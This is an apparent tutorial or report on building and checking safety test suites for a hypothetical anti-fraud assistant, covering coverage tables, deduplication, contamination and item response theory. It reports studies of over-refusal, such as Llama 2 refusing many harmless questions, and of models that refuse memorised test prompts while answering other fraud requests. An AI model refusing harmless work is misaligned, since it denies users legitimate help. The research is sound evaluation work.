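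*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests how assistants respond to harmless requests. An assistant that refuses every message would score perfectly on the fraud suite, and XSTest is designed to detect such assistants. It contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process or where to buy a can of coke, divided into ten types of 25. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, most of which differ from a safe question by a few words.

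The researchers tested models released in 2023. Llama 2, with its developer's original instructions, completely refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It completely refused 24 of the 25 questions that put violence or crime in a harmless setting such as a video game. GPT-4 refused about 6% of the safe questions, nearly all of them about the private details of fictional characters. A Mistral model with no safety instructions answered almost every safe question, but it also complied with the most dangerous requests. The researchers attribute the refusals to models reacting to individual words, which are also the basis of a definition by wording.

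XSTest is not quite a functional test suite, because it requires only that a model not refuse the safe questions and doesn't specify what a correct answer contains. It includes unsafe questions to check the findings on the safe ones, not as a full evaluation of safety. The operator could borrow the design by pairing each fraud template with a harmless request, such as how to add a cousin to one's own card. This would test whether the assistant distinguishes fraud from ordinary banking, but only in short English questions.

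*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends these methods to ten languages, with 27 functions in most of them and 25 in Mandarin. It omits tests for reclaimed slurs and for innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, and it rewrites the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. A list of functions drawn up in English may therefore need changes before testers can use it in other languages. The suite is much bigger than the original, with 36,582 texts by the count in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

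*AutoTestForge* (2025) proposes a way to generate such tests automatically and lists other descendants of CheckList, including one for clinical medicine and one covering 12 languages of different types. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the approach to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Uppaal and colleagues' prompt sets follow the same principle as the contrasts in HateCheck.

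The HateCheck paper warns that a good result on one of its tests shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, and that users should not treat it as evidence of the model's general ability. The same warning applies to any suite built from a list of functions, since nobody can show that the list is complete.

### A precedent in patent law

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in patents that claim a class of things by what they do. In *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled that such a patent must describe either a "representative number of species" (members of the class) or structural features that the members share. It declined to set a number, because that depends on the invention and the field.

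The same court applied the rule in *AbbVie Deutschland GmbH & Co. v. Janssen Biotech, Inc.* (2014). AbbVie had claimed every fully human antibody that binds to a certain protein and lets go of it slowly enough. Its patents described about 300 examples, all derived from one antibody and at least 90% similar in the regions that matter. More than 200 differed from a single antibody by one amino acid. The claims also covered a competitor's drug, Stelara, which was only about 50% similar. AbbVie argued that its examples spanned the full range of binding rates, but the judges answered that binding was the desired result and that the examples represented only a small part of the class. They upheld the jury's verdict against the patents, though they would have accepted an established link between structure and function.

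Like AbbVie's patent, the fraud suite has many examples from one part of the class. But the patent rule exists to stop inventors from excluding others from things they did not invent, and the judges looked only at what AbbVie had described. They did not need to estimate how often anything fails, whereas an operator can describe every kind of fraud perfectly and still not know how its assistant responds.

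### The category-partition method

After defining the class, the operator can divide it systematically. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes a procedure for ordinary software that transfers fairly well. The tester reads the program's specification and lists features of the input and environment that could affect the program's behavior. The tester then divides each feature into a few values, notes which values cannot occur together, has a tool generate the remaining combinations, and writes a test for each one.

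Ostrand and Balcer's example is a command that searches a file for a piece of text. It has seven features, including the length of the text, whether it is in quotation marks and whether the file exists. Each feature has two to four values, which gives 1,944 combinations. Many are impossible, such as an empty text that contains several spaces, and ruling these out leaves 678. Ostrand and Balcer then limited four values that cause errors, such as a missing file, to one test each, which reduced the total to 125. They did the same for three unusual values, which left 40.

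Ruling out impossible combinations loses nothing, but the later reductions depend on the uniformity assumption. Ostrand and Balcer assume, for example, that a missing file causes the same error whatever text the user is looking for. A programmer can confirm that by reading the code. A tester might similarly assume that the fraud assistant refuses every request that mentions a stolen passport, and test only one such request, in English. Nobody can confirm that assumption by inspecting the model, and the suite is supposed to find out whether the refusal holds in other languages and formats.

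Ostrand and Balcer also report that the developers of a system of about 35,000 programming statements used the method to create 1,022 tests, which led them to 39 bugs. An independent group then tested the same system and reported 61 further problems, 19 of them faults in the program itself. The systematically chosen tests had therefore missed at least 19 faults, so a filled-in table can make a test suite seem more complete than it is.

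### 3,600 combinations of identity fraud

Suppose the operator of the fraud assistant groups its 20 templates into 10 kinds of fraud and adds four other features that might affect the assistant's behaviour.

| Feature | Number of values | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of fraud | 10 | Card in a relative's name, altered driving licence, bank security questions and seven others |
| Request form | 6 | Direct question, computer program, film script, letter to complete, text to translate, question about a pasted document |
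| Language | 5 | English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Vietnamese |
| User context | 4 | None given, bank employee, journalist, fraud investigator |
| Conversation length | 3 | 1 message, 2 to 5 messages, 6 or more |

There are 10 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 combinations, and each is a cell. The original 500 prompts are all single-message direct questions in English with no context, so they occupy 10 cells, or about 0.3% of the total, with an average of 50 prompts per occupied cell.

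Some combinations may be impossible. If one of the six forms were a request split across several messages, that form could not occur in a one-message conversation, and the table would have 200 fewer cells. Other values can change whether an input belongs to the class. A user who has the account holder's written consent is not committing identity fraud, so that context belongs among the harmless contrasts rather than in this table.

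Most of the effort goes into writing a believable prompt for each cell, checking that it belongs to the class and judging the response, since a computer could send all 3,600 prompts in an afternoon. A sixth feature with three values would raise the total to 10,800, and a seventh with four would raise it to 43,200.

*Combinatorial testing* reduces the work by covering every combination of a few features at a time. A suite has *pairwise* coverage if every value of each feature appears at least once with every value of every other feature. Testers call such a suite a covering array. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, testers can require the same for combinations of three or more features, but this takes more work.

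The five features in the fraud example produce 299 pairs of values, and the original suite covers 46 of them. At least 60 tests are necessary to cover them all, because there are 10 × 6 = 60 pairs of a kind of fraud with a request form and each test can contain only one. Sixty are also enough if the operator arranges the other features carefully. It can give each kind of fraud six tests, one in each form. For a card in a relative's name, they might be:

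| Request form | Language | User context | Conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | English | None given | 1 message |
| Computer program | Portuguese | Bank employee | 2 to 5 messages |
| Film script | Turkish | Journalist | 6 or more |
| Letter to complete | Hindi | Fraud investigator | 1 message |
| Text to translate | Vietnamese | None given | 2 to 5 messages |
| Question about a pasted document | English | Bank employee | 6 or more |

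These six tests include every language, context and conversation length. The operator repeats the pattern for the other nine kinds, changing how the languages, contexts and lengths are combined so that the remaining pairs also appear. In practice, software arranges the combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several such tools, including ACTS and PICT, and describes how testers exclude invalid combinations.

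Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three features at once. For example, the assistant might explain how to pass a bank's security questions only when the request is for a film script in Portuguese. There are 10 × 6 × 5 = 300 combinations of kind, form and language, so 60 tests leave at least 240 untested. Covering every triple requires at least 300 tests, and 300 are enough if suitably arranged. The operator has already paid for 500 prompts, so it could have covered every triple with 200 left over.

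One test in a cell may not be enough, because the assistant's responses vary between attempts. Suppose it helps with 20% of requests in Portuguese, whatever their other features. If the 60 tests are split equally among the five languages, the 12 in Portuguese have about a 93% chance of exposing the problem at least once. If the assistant instead helps 20% of the time only with film scripts about bank security questions, the suite's single test of that combination has a 20% chance of exposing the problem. The operator can use the leftover prompts to repeat or paraphrase the tests for the combinations it considers most dangerous.

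The meaning of "every pair" depends on how the tester defines the features. If the operator treated form and language as one feature with 30 values, covering every pair would require at least 300 tests instead of 60, and the suite would include every combination of kind, form and language. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about images. It ran a complete library of altered images and questions, then measured how many of the failures a smaller suite would have found. The operator could do the same with all 3,600 cells on one version of the assistant and use the result to decide whether 60 or 300 tests are enough for later versions.

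### Choosing features and finding missing ones

Combinatorial coverage applies only to features on the list. If the assistant has a weakness for helping whenever a message contains spelling mistakes, but every prompt in the suite is spelled correctly, all 3,600 cells could still pass.

In the category-partition method, testers take features from the specification, but when choosing values they can also use their experience of where errors tend to occur. Language models have no specification detailed enough to supply a full list of features. An operator can start with the definition of the class and its boundary cases, then add features that have affected other models, including the length and small details of wording that changed behaviour in the Aithos experiments. Interviews also help, as they did for HateCheck, and for identity fraud an operator could interview people such as bank investigators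 and victims. Ostrand and Balcer recommend that testers divide the program independently of its designers, because a fresh view makes them more likely to find errors.

Some researchers divide inputs by what happens inside the model instead. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called DeepCT, which creates inputs until they have activated many combinations of neurons. Nobody has to think of features in advance, but the method can take a lot of computation for large models. *M³-Test* also cites evidence that activating more neurons does not reliably expose more defects, so it judges suites by the failures they find.

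An easy way to check whether a proposed feature matters is to change it while leaving everything else alone. The operator could take 50 prompts from different cells, add spelling mistakes to each and run both versions several times. If the failure rate clearly changes, spelling belongs on the list. Otherwise, there is some reason to leave it out, although a feature can matter only in combination with another.

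Uneven results within a cell suggest that the division is missing a feature. HateCheck, by Röttger and colleagues, has one function for slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. The missing feature there was which slur a text used. One model labelled about 40% of these texts correctly overall, but when the researchers separated the texts by slur, it was right every time for one slur and wrong every time for three others.

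When a model's answers vary, the operator has to distinguish real differences between prompts from chance. Suppose the operator runs each of a cell's 20 prompts 50 times, and the assistant helps, which counts as a failure, in 10% of all runs. If every prompt had the same 10% failure rate, each would fail about five times and rarely more than 12. If two prompts fail every time and the other 18 never do, those two have something in common that the list of features leaves out. The operator can compare them with the others, guess what it is and write new prompts to test the guess. The test needs new prompts because two failing prompts always share some peculiarity, and most peculiarities have no effect.

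The fraud suite cannot provide this kind of evidence because all 500 tests ended in refusal, which leaves no variation to explain. The operator can run the same prompts on an earlier or weaker version of the assistant and see which ones it answers, though the current version may have different weaknesses. When a customer or an independent tester gets the assistant to help with fraud, the operator should also find the cell that conversation belongs to. If it fits no cell, the division is missing a value or a whole feature. If it falls in a cell where every test passed, and those tests still pass when run again, the assistant probably treats some inputs in that cell differently from others.

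## Finding repetition and deciding what to keep

The original fraud suite averages 50 prompts in each of the 10 cells it reaches. Before writing prompts for the other 3,590 cells, the operator can find out how many of those 50 are really different. The suite's 500 prompts form 124,750 pairs, and at ten seconds per pair, a person would need almost 350 hours to compare them all. Testers therefore usually have a program pick out the likely duplicates, starting with the method that takes the least computation, and check the doubtful ones by hand.

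### Exact matches and shared words

The simplest check is to convert every prompt to lower case, remove extra spaces and search for identical text. This finds copying mistakes, but 25 paraphrases of the same prompt would pass because each is worded differently. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing whether language models have dangerous capabilities, reports that no two of its 200 harmful requests were identical, although the most similar pair scored 0.974 out of 1 on a measure of overlap.

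That measure was *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of elements two texts share by the number of distinct elements in the two combined. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in two prompts, the score is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. Programs often compare *shingles*, short overlapping runs of characters, instead of whole words, so that "card" and "cards" still partly match. With runs of eight characters, 155 of the 19,900 pairs in *FUSE* scored at least 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, 38 of the 200 requests were redundant, leaving 162. Error margins calculated from all 200 would therefore be about a tenth too narrow.

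Overlap scores are easy to calculate and explain, but they measure similarity in wording, not in what the user wants. The table compares the whole words in four prompts with those in "How do I get a card in my cousin's name without telling him?"

| Second prompt | Words shared | Score | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get a card in my brother's name without telling him? | 12 of 14 | 0.86 | Drop one |
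| How do I get a card in my own name without telling him? | 12 of 14 | 0.86 | Keep both, because the second is harmless |
| What's the way to take out credit as my cousin behind his back? | 1 of 25 | 0.04 | Drop one |
| The original question in Portuguese | Few or none | About 0 | Keep both, because the language differs |

No threshold gives the best decision in all four rows. The first two prompts have the same score but need different decisions, and the paraphrase in the third row scores almost as low as the translation. Because paraphrases can score this low, a low score is weak evidence that two sets of prompts ask for different things. *FUSE* concludes that its 200 requests ask for different things than 298 prompts from another of its tests because no pair reached 0.5, but paraphrases could easily score lower than that.

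A refinement called *TF-IDF* gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so two prompts that share "passport" score higher than two that share "how". *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's set of factual questions, used it to catch repetition that an earlier filter might have missed. The original set included 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers reviewed every pair that scored above 0.4 by hand instead of deleting questions automatically.

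### Embeddings and greedy removal

Testers use *embeddings* to find paraphrases that share few words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, and similar texts should get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists *u* and *v* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖). It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common.

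An embedding should give a high similarity score to the original question and a prompt about taking out credit behind a cousin's back. It may also give a high score to the harmless question about the user's own name, which is on the same subject and differs from the original by one word. Developers build some embedding models to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same numbers. This helps in search, but an operator who filtered the fraud suite with such a model might delete the Portuguese prompts.

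Once every pair of prompts has a similarity score, the usual way to choose which prompts to keep is *greedy removal*. The program keeps the first prompt, then goes through the others in order and keeps each one only if its score with every prompt already kept is below the threshold. The order can change the result. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, prompts A and B score 0.88, B and C also score 0.88, and A and C score 0.75. The program keeps A and C if A comes first, but only B if B comes first. An operator can therefore put the prompts it most wants to keep, such as those taken from real conversations, at the top of the list.

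*GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates variations of mathematics problems, describes a cosine similarity of 0.85 as a widely recognised cut-off for near-duplicates. But *SimpleQA Verified* found that 0.77 worked well with Google's Gemini embeddings, and Golchin and Wetter (2026) write in *Intent Laundering* that no threshold is universally accepted. They are right, because different embedding models score on different scales. One model may give two unrelated English sentences 0.1 and another 0.6. Scores also depend on the subject, so a suite made up entirely of questions about bank fraud will have high scores throughout, because the prompts share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

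### Same wording or same reasoning

Even with a perfect measure of similarity, testers would have to decide what kind of repetition to remove. Two benchmarks from 2026 differ in this choice.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them. They took opening messages from real conversations with ChatGPT and used other models to filter them down to 1,047 candidates. They then merged duplicates and removed near-duplicates with a cosine similarity above 0.85, which left 368. They removed another 46 by hand, some because they were not in English and others because they resembled messages already in the set. The similarity filter had therefore missed some of the repetition they wanted to remove.

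The same researchers also used cosine similarity to preserve topic and tone when they had models rewrite some real messages. They discarded any rewrite that scored below 0.75 against its source. A low score was desirable in the earlier step but is a reason for rejection here, so the score alone doesn't measure quality.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition of a duplicate. Its software generates exam questions from textbooks on finance and machine learning. It tells the model writing them to treat two questions as duplicates if they test the same concept, rely on the same method or follow the same pattern of reasoning, even if the wording, numbers and setting differ. Two questions about the present value of a bond would count as duplicates even if one was about a pension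 fund and the other about a lottery winner.

After the model has written a chapter's questions, a greedy filter embeds each question together with its correct answer and removes any whose similarity to one already kept is above 0.90. The filter removed about 13% of the accepted questions in corporate finance and 3% in machine learning. Corporate finance questions may have been more repetitive, or they may use a narrower vocabulary. The filter cannot enforce the rule about reasoning, because two questions can need the same calculation without having similar embeddings. A person who read all the questions in a random tenth of the chapters found no duplicates within any chapter, which is some evidence that the instructions worked. The filter compares questions only within a chapter, so it could miss repetition between chapters.

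The broader rule makes sense for an exam, where a student who can solve one bond problem can probably solve another, but it would remove too much from the fraud suite. The English and Portuguese credit card questions ask for the same method of fraud, so the operator would drop one of them, although an assistant may refuse one and answer the other. The EUDAIMONIA rule could wrongly keep a paraphrase whose wording is unusual enough to score 0.8. A better rule is that two prompts are duplicates if they belong to the same cell, request the same thing and should receive the same response. The operator can use similarity scores to choose which pairs to check against this rule.

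### The duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

Repetition is common even in well-known safety benchmarks. Golchin and Wetter looked for near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. At each of several similarity thresholds between 0.7 and 0.99, they labelled a prompt as duplicated if it matched at least one other prompt in the collection, and as unique otherwise.

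At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-identical to another prompt. At 0.99, where matching texts are almost exact copies, more than 11% still had a match. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85.

Because these numbers depend so heavily on the threshold, Golchin and Wetter compared each safety collection with a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They kept the sizes equal because a prompt in a larger collection has more chances to match another prompt. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the problems in the AdvBench-sized sample were unique. In the smaller HarmBench-sized sample, 3.5% were duplicated, less than a quarter of HarmBench's rate.

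The comparison is useful but not entirely fair, because a school mathematics problem is usually a short story with its own characters, objects and numbers, while an AdvBench prompt is typically a one-sentence instruction. Some of the gap at 0.85 may come from this difference in genre. This objection is weaker at 0.95, and much weaker at 0.99, where two texts need to be almost the same. The finding that nearly half of AdvBench is near-identical at 0.95 is therefore more secure than the finding that only 11% is unique at 0.85.

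Removing duplicates would leave more than that 11% (about 57 prompts), because a tester would also keep one prompt from each group of matches. If the other 463 prompts fell into groups of five, for example, about 150 would remain.

Golchin and Wetter argue that one response is enough to evaluate a whole group of duplicates, since they all express one harmful intent. This is roughly true for coverage but overstated for behaviour, because experiments by Uppaal and colleagues suggest that a model may respond safely to one wording of a request and unsafely to another. A tester who keeps one prompt from each group saves money but can no longer measure how much wording affects the response.

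### Overlap with the training data

A suite without internal repetition may still repeat the model's training data. If the fraud assistant learned to refuse the exact questions in the suite, 500 refusals are poor evidence of how it will respond to other questions.

Developers usually look for this kind of overlap by searching the training data for long runs of text that also appear in the test. Such searches miss *semantic duplicates*, training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, or a more general problem with the same solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest.

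The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each test item and every training example. For two sets of programming problems, they then had a language model judge samples of the closest matches. Among pairs in the top 0.1% by similarity, the share of true duplicates was near zero at the lowest scores and between 60% and 85% at scores above 0.8. All the problems in one set had a semantic duplicate in the training data, as did about 76% of those in the other. The 76% is probably an underestimate, because the judge missed many of the duplicates that the researchers identified by hand and nobody checked lower-ranked matches.

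Standard methods found very few of these duplicates. The researchers tried filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had described for their own models, and none removed more than 6.5%. A filter that combined a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 with a search for shared runs of 13 words removed less than 0.1%.

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how duplicates in training data affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half, including the one with no duplicates in the training data. When they trained it on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates, accuracy barely changed. Even when only 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the half without duplicates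 rose by 10 or 11 points. The model mostly did no better on related tests from other sources, although one of these was so hard for it that any improvement would have been difficult to see.

Suppose training on refusals works in a similar way, and the developer trains the assistant on 15 paraphrases of each template in the fraud suite and keeps the other 10 for testing. The assistant may refuse all the held-out paraphrases because it has learned to recognise the templates, while still answering other kinds of fraud requests. To detect this, the operator would need prompts from a different source, such as questions written by a fraud investigator who has never seen the templates. But the experiments measured accuracy on reasoning and programming problems, and refusals may behave differently. In the Aithos experiments, some models behaved worse on the published prompt than on reworded versions,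 so exposure to a prompt might make a model look less safe than it is.

The operator can also use the similarity bands to choose its own threshold. It can sort the pairs in its suite by score, have two people label 50 pairs from each band, and see which bands contain the duplicates. Suppose the labels look like this.

| Cosine similarity | Pairs in the suite | Duplicates among the 50 labelled | Estimated duplicate pairs |
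|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 600 | 48 | 576 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2,000 | 30 | 1,200 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 20,000 | 5 | 2,000 |

The operator could let a program remove duplicates from pairs scoring above 0.90 and review pairs between 0.80 and 0.90 by hand. In the lowest band, nine out of ten pairs are not duplicates, so automatic removal would delete many distinct items. But that band also contains most of the duplicates in the table, because it has so many more pairs.

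### Prompts that separate models in the same way

Two prompts that look nothing alike can still be redundant for comparing models. Suppose an evaluator tests ten assistants and the same four fail both a question about altering a driving licence and a request to translate a forged bank letter. Either prompt alone would have separated those four from the other six. To find this kind of repetition, an evaluator has to compare responses from many models.

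Evaluators look for repetition because long benchmarks are expensive to run. But Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, point out that the average score on a shorter version depends partly on how difficult the chosen questions are. A model tested on the ten easiest prompts will look safer than one tested on the ten hardest.

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, addresses this by estimating the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ passes an item is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>). The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and its discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that chance changes with ability. In a safety test, "ability" may mean little more than a tendency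 to refuse.

If a model passes an item with probability *P*, the item provides *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) units of information about the model's ability, where *a* is the item's discrimination. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides one unit about a model that has an even chance of passing, but only about a hundredth of a unit about a model that passes 99.75% of the time. *Adaptive testing* therefore estimates the model's ability after every response and then chooses the most informative remaining item.

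Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), including two researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applied these methods to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They first asked how many different things the benchmarks measure, and found that three factors explained 77% of the variation between models. They call these factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they say the labels only summarise statistical patterns. Some of their checks supported two factors instead of three, but none supported one.

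HarmBench and a similar benchmark called SORRY-Bench ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89 between the abilities they measured. Running both to compare models is largely repetition. Models that did well on these two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Averaging all three scores would partly cancel out the difference between strict and permissive models.

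About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard. The estimates had 18% to 34% less error than those from ten random items and required 97% to 99% less testing than the whole benchmark. In a concurrent paper, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues also conclude that most responses in a full suite do little to help rank models.

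### Whether ten prompts are enough

Ten prompts can reproduce a benchmark score without showing that the benchmark covers the class, so a matching score would not justify the operator in cutting its suite to ten prompts and keeping the coverage claim. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their short tests do not show whether a benchmark predicts safety in deployment or whether the chosen items will stay useful for future models.

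An accurate score can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a benchmark has 300 fraud prompts and an assistant fails only three, all film scripts in Portuguese. A short test that estimates the assistant's score at 99% is exactly right, but ten prompts drawn at random have only about a 10% chance of including any of those three. Adaptive testing would not necessarily do better, because it selects prompts to estimate overall ability rather than to find unusual weaknesses.

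The method also discards items that every model passes or every model fails, since these cannot distinguish one model from another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items, along with unanswered ones, before fitting their model. This makes sense for ranking, but it could reduce coverage. If every model refused all 500 prompts in the fraud suite, the method would discard the whole suite. It could also delete the only prompt in a cell because no current model fails it, even though a later model might.

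Many of the models used to check the short tests were also close relatives of models used to choose the items. In each trial, the researchers chose the items using a random three-quarters of the models and tried them on the remaining quarter. The full list includes 36 of Alibaba's Qwen models, so a random split would put Qwen models in both groups.

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods of predicting full scores from a few items, on 19 benchmarks. All the methods relied on new models being similar to old ones. Their predictions became markedly less accurate when the new models were stronger than those used to develop the method, and few methods then beat simply averaging the scores on a sample of items. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails where evaluators most need it, on new models whose capabilities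 are still unknown.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Scales++* (2025) calls it a fragile assumption that future models will fail on the same items as earlier ones, and proposes choosing items by the mental skills they require. *MINCE* (2026), which proposes a rival way of shortening benchmarks, tested an established method, tinyBenchmarks, on a large set of exam questions. The errors in its estimates ranged from 0.1 percentage points for one model to 17 for another. An evaluator with a new model would not know how large the error was without running the full test.

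There is also some evidence in favour of short tests. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that shortened benchmarks compared models almost as well on fresh questions from the same dataset as on the questions they were chosen from, so they had not merely captured the quirks of particular items. But they could reliably detect only large differences between models, and the result does not show that they would work for questions from other sources. In the fraud example, a similar result would show that ten paraphrases can stand in for another 490, but not for cases in Portuguese.

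A single score can also hide differences between types of request. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied 81 models on HarmBench and tried to predict which prompts each model would refuse. Their predictions were clearly better when they estimated each model's ability separately for direct requests, requests placed in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two models with the same overall score may therefore have quite different weaknesses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one ability per model for the whole of HarmBench, but the two studies are not directly comparable because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 of its items and Stewart and colleagues used 398. Similarly, Ai2, the American research institute that developed Olmo 3, reports that performance on WildJailbreak, a benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless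 prompts, depends more on safety for the harmful prompts and more on general reasoning for the harmless ones.

The statistics are less settled than for human exams, which may have thousands of test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often violate the assumptions of the standard methods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran into this problem when they split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, or 68% after a statistical correction.

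Careful selection matters less as the short test gets longer. With 50 items, random selection estimated scores at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also found that a random sample combined with a simple regression beat most more elaborate methods when the models were alike. An operator could therefore draw 50 prompts at random from its full suite for a quick check between versions, as long as it still runs the full suite before claiming coverage.

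### What to keep

The operator should remove repetition separately within each cell, so that a filter cannot leave a cell empty. It should keep harmless contrasts and regression tests no matter how similar they look. If only one prompt covers a cell, the operator should keep it even if every known model refuses it.

The operator can also keep some paraphrases on purpose. In the fraud suite, one prompt for each of the 20 templates would preserve the original coverage, and four more wordings of each would give a rough idea of how much wording matters. That uses 100 prompts and frees the other 400, more than the 300 needed to cover every combination of three features in the earlier table. When reporting results, the operator should count the 20 requests separately from their rewordings.

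In a sample of real traffic, however, duplicates reflect how often people ask for something. Suppose that 60 out of 100 real fraud requests are nearly the same credit card question, which the assistant always refuses. The other 40 are all different, and it answers four of them. The failure rate is 4%. If the operator removes the repeated questions, 41 prompts remain and the rate appears to be almost 10%. To claim a rate, the operator should keep the duplicates or record how many requests each remaining prompt represents. EUDAIMONIA removed near-duplicates to keep narrow patterns from dominating, so its scores don't estimate how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary conversations.

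The operator should save the prompts it deletes and record the similarity measure, the embedding model, the threshold, the order of removal and the number of prompts before and after. A reviewer could then rerun the filter at another threshold. If a threshold of 0.85 leaves 140 prompts and a threshold of 0.90 leaves 310, the reviewer should know that before accepting either number as the size of the suite.

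## Measuring how diverse a suite is

A *diversity score* measures variety without a threshold for what counts as a duplicate. It combines the similarities between all the prompts into one number, so a small change in the similarity of two prompts changes the score only slightly. An operator can use the score to choose between two suites of the same size, decide which prompt to run next, or notice that the model writing the prompts has started to repeat itself. But different scores depend on different properties of the suite, and a suite can score well without finding more failures.

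### What the main scores reward

*Mean pairwise distance* is the simplest score. The distance between two prompts is 1 minus their similarity, and the score is the average distance over all pairs. Repetition lowers it only slightly. If the 25 paraphrases of each fraud template count as identical and different templates have nothing in common, only 6,000 of the suite's 124,750 pairs are duplicates, and the mean distance is 0.95. Five hundred prompts with nothing in common would score 1, so the suite's 480 redundant prompts lower its score by only 5%.

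*Compression-based distance* needs no embeddings. File compression programs shorten a text partly by not storing repeated passages in full, so two similar prompts compress together to little more than the size of one. If *C*(*x*) is the length of *x* after compression and *xy* is *x* followed by *y*, the *normalized compression distance* between *x* and *y* is [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)). For two prompts that compress to 100 bytes each, the distance is 0.05 if they compress to 105 bytes together and 0.95 if they compress to 195. Like a word-overlap score, this distance increases with new wording whether or not the request is new.

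In 2016 Feldt, Poulding, Clark and Yoo extended this distance from pairs to whole suites and called the result *test set diameter*. The calculation takes the compressed length of all the tests together, subtracts the compressed length of the shortest test, and divides by the greatest compressed length of the suite with any one test left out. The diameter is the highest value this calculation gives for the suite or any of its subsets.

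*Geometric diversity* treats each input's embedding as an arrow and measures the volume the arrows span. If the rows of a matrix *V* are the embeddings, the score is the determinant of *VV*<sup>T</sup>, which equals the square of that volume. For two arrows of length 1 with cosine similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². It is 1 for unrelated prompts, 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5 and 0.02 for a similarity of 0.99, so near-duplicates lower this score far more than they lower mean distance.

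One exact duplicate reduces the determinant to zero, however varied the rest of the suite is. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) therefore tell testers to delete duplicates before calculating it. They also point out that the determinant is zero when a suite has more inputs than the embedding has dimensions. If every embedding vector has length 1, adding an input cannot raise the determinant, so it is useful only for comparing suites of the same size.

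Friedman and Dieng introduced the *Vendi score* in 2022 as an estimate of how many different items a set effectively contains. It is calculated from a table *K* of the similarities between every pair of the *n* prompts, with 1s on the diagonal because each prompt is identical to itself. The eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>*n*</sub>, add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the suite belonging to one independent theme. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λ<sub>*i*</sub> ln λ<sub>*i*</sub>).

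For example, a suite of four prompts might consist of two unrelated pairs of exact duplicates. The rows of *K* are then (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the eigenvalues of *K*/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The zeros contribute nothing, so the entropy is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2. The Vendi score is therefore 2, the same as for a suite of two unrelated prompts.

| Four prompts | Mean distance | Geometric diversity | Vendi score |
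|---|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
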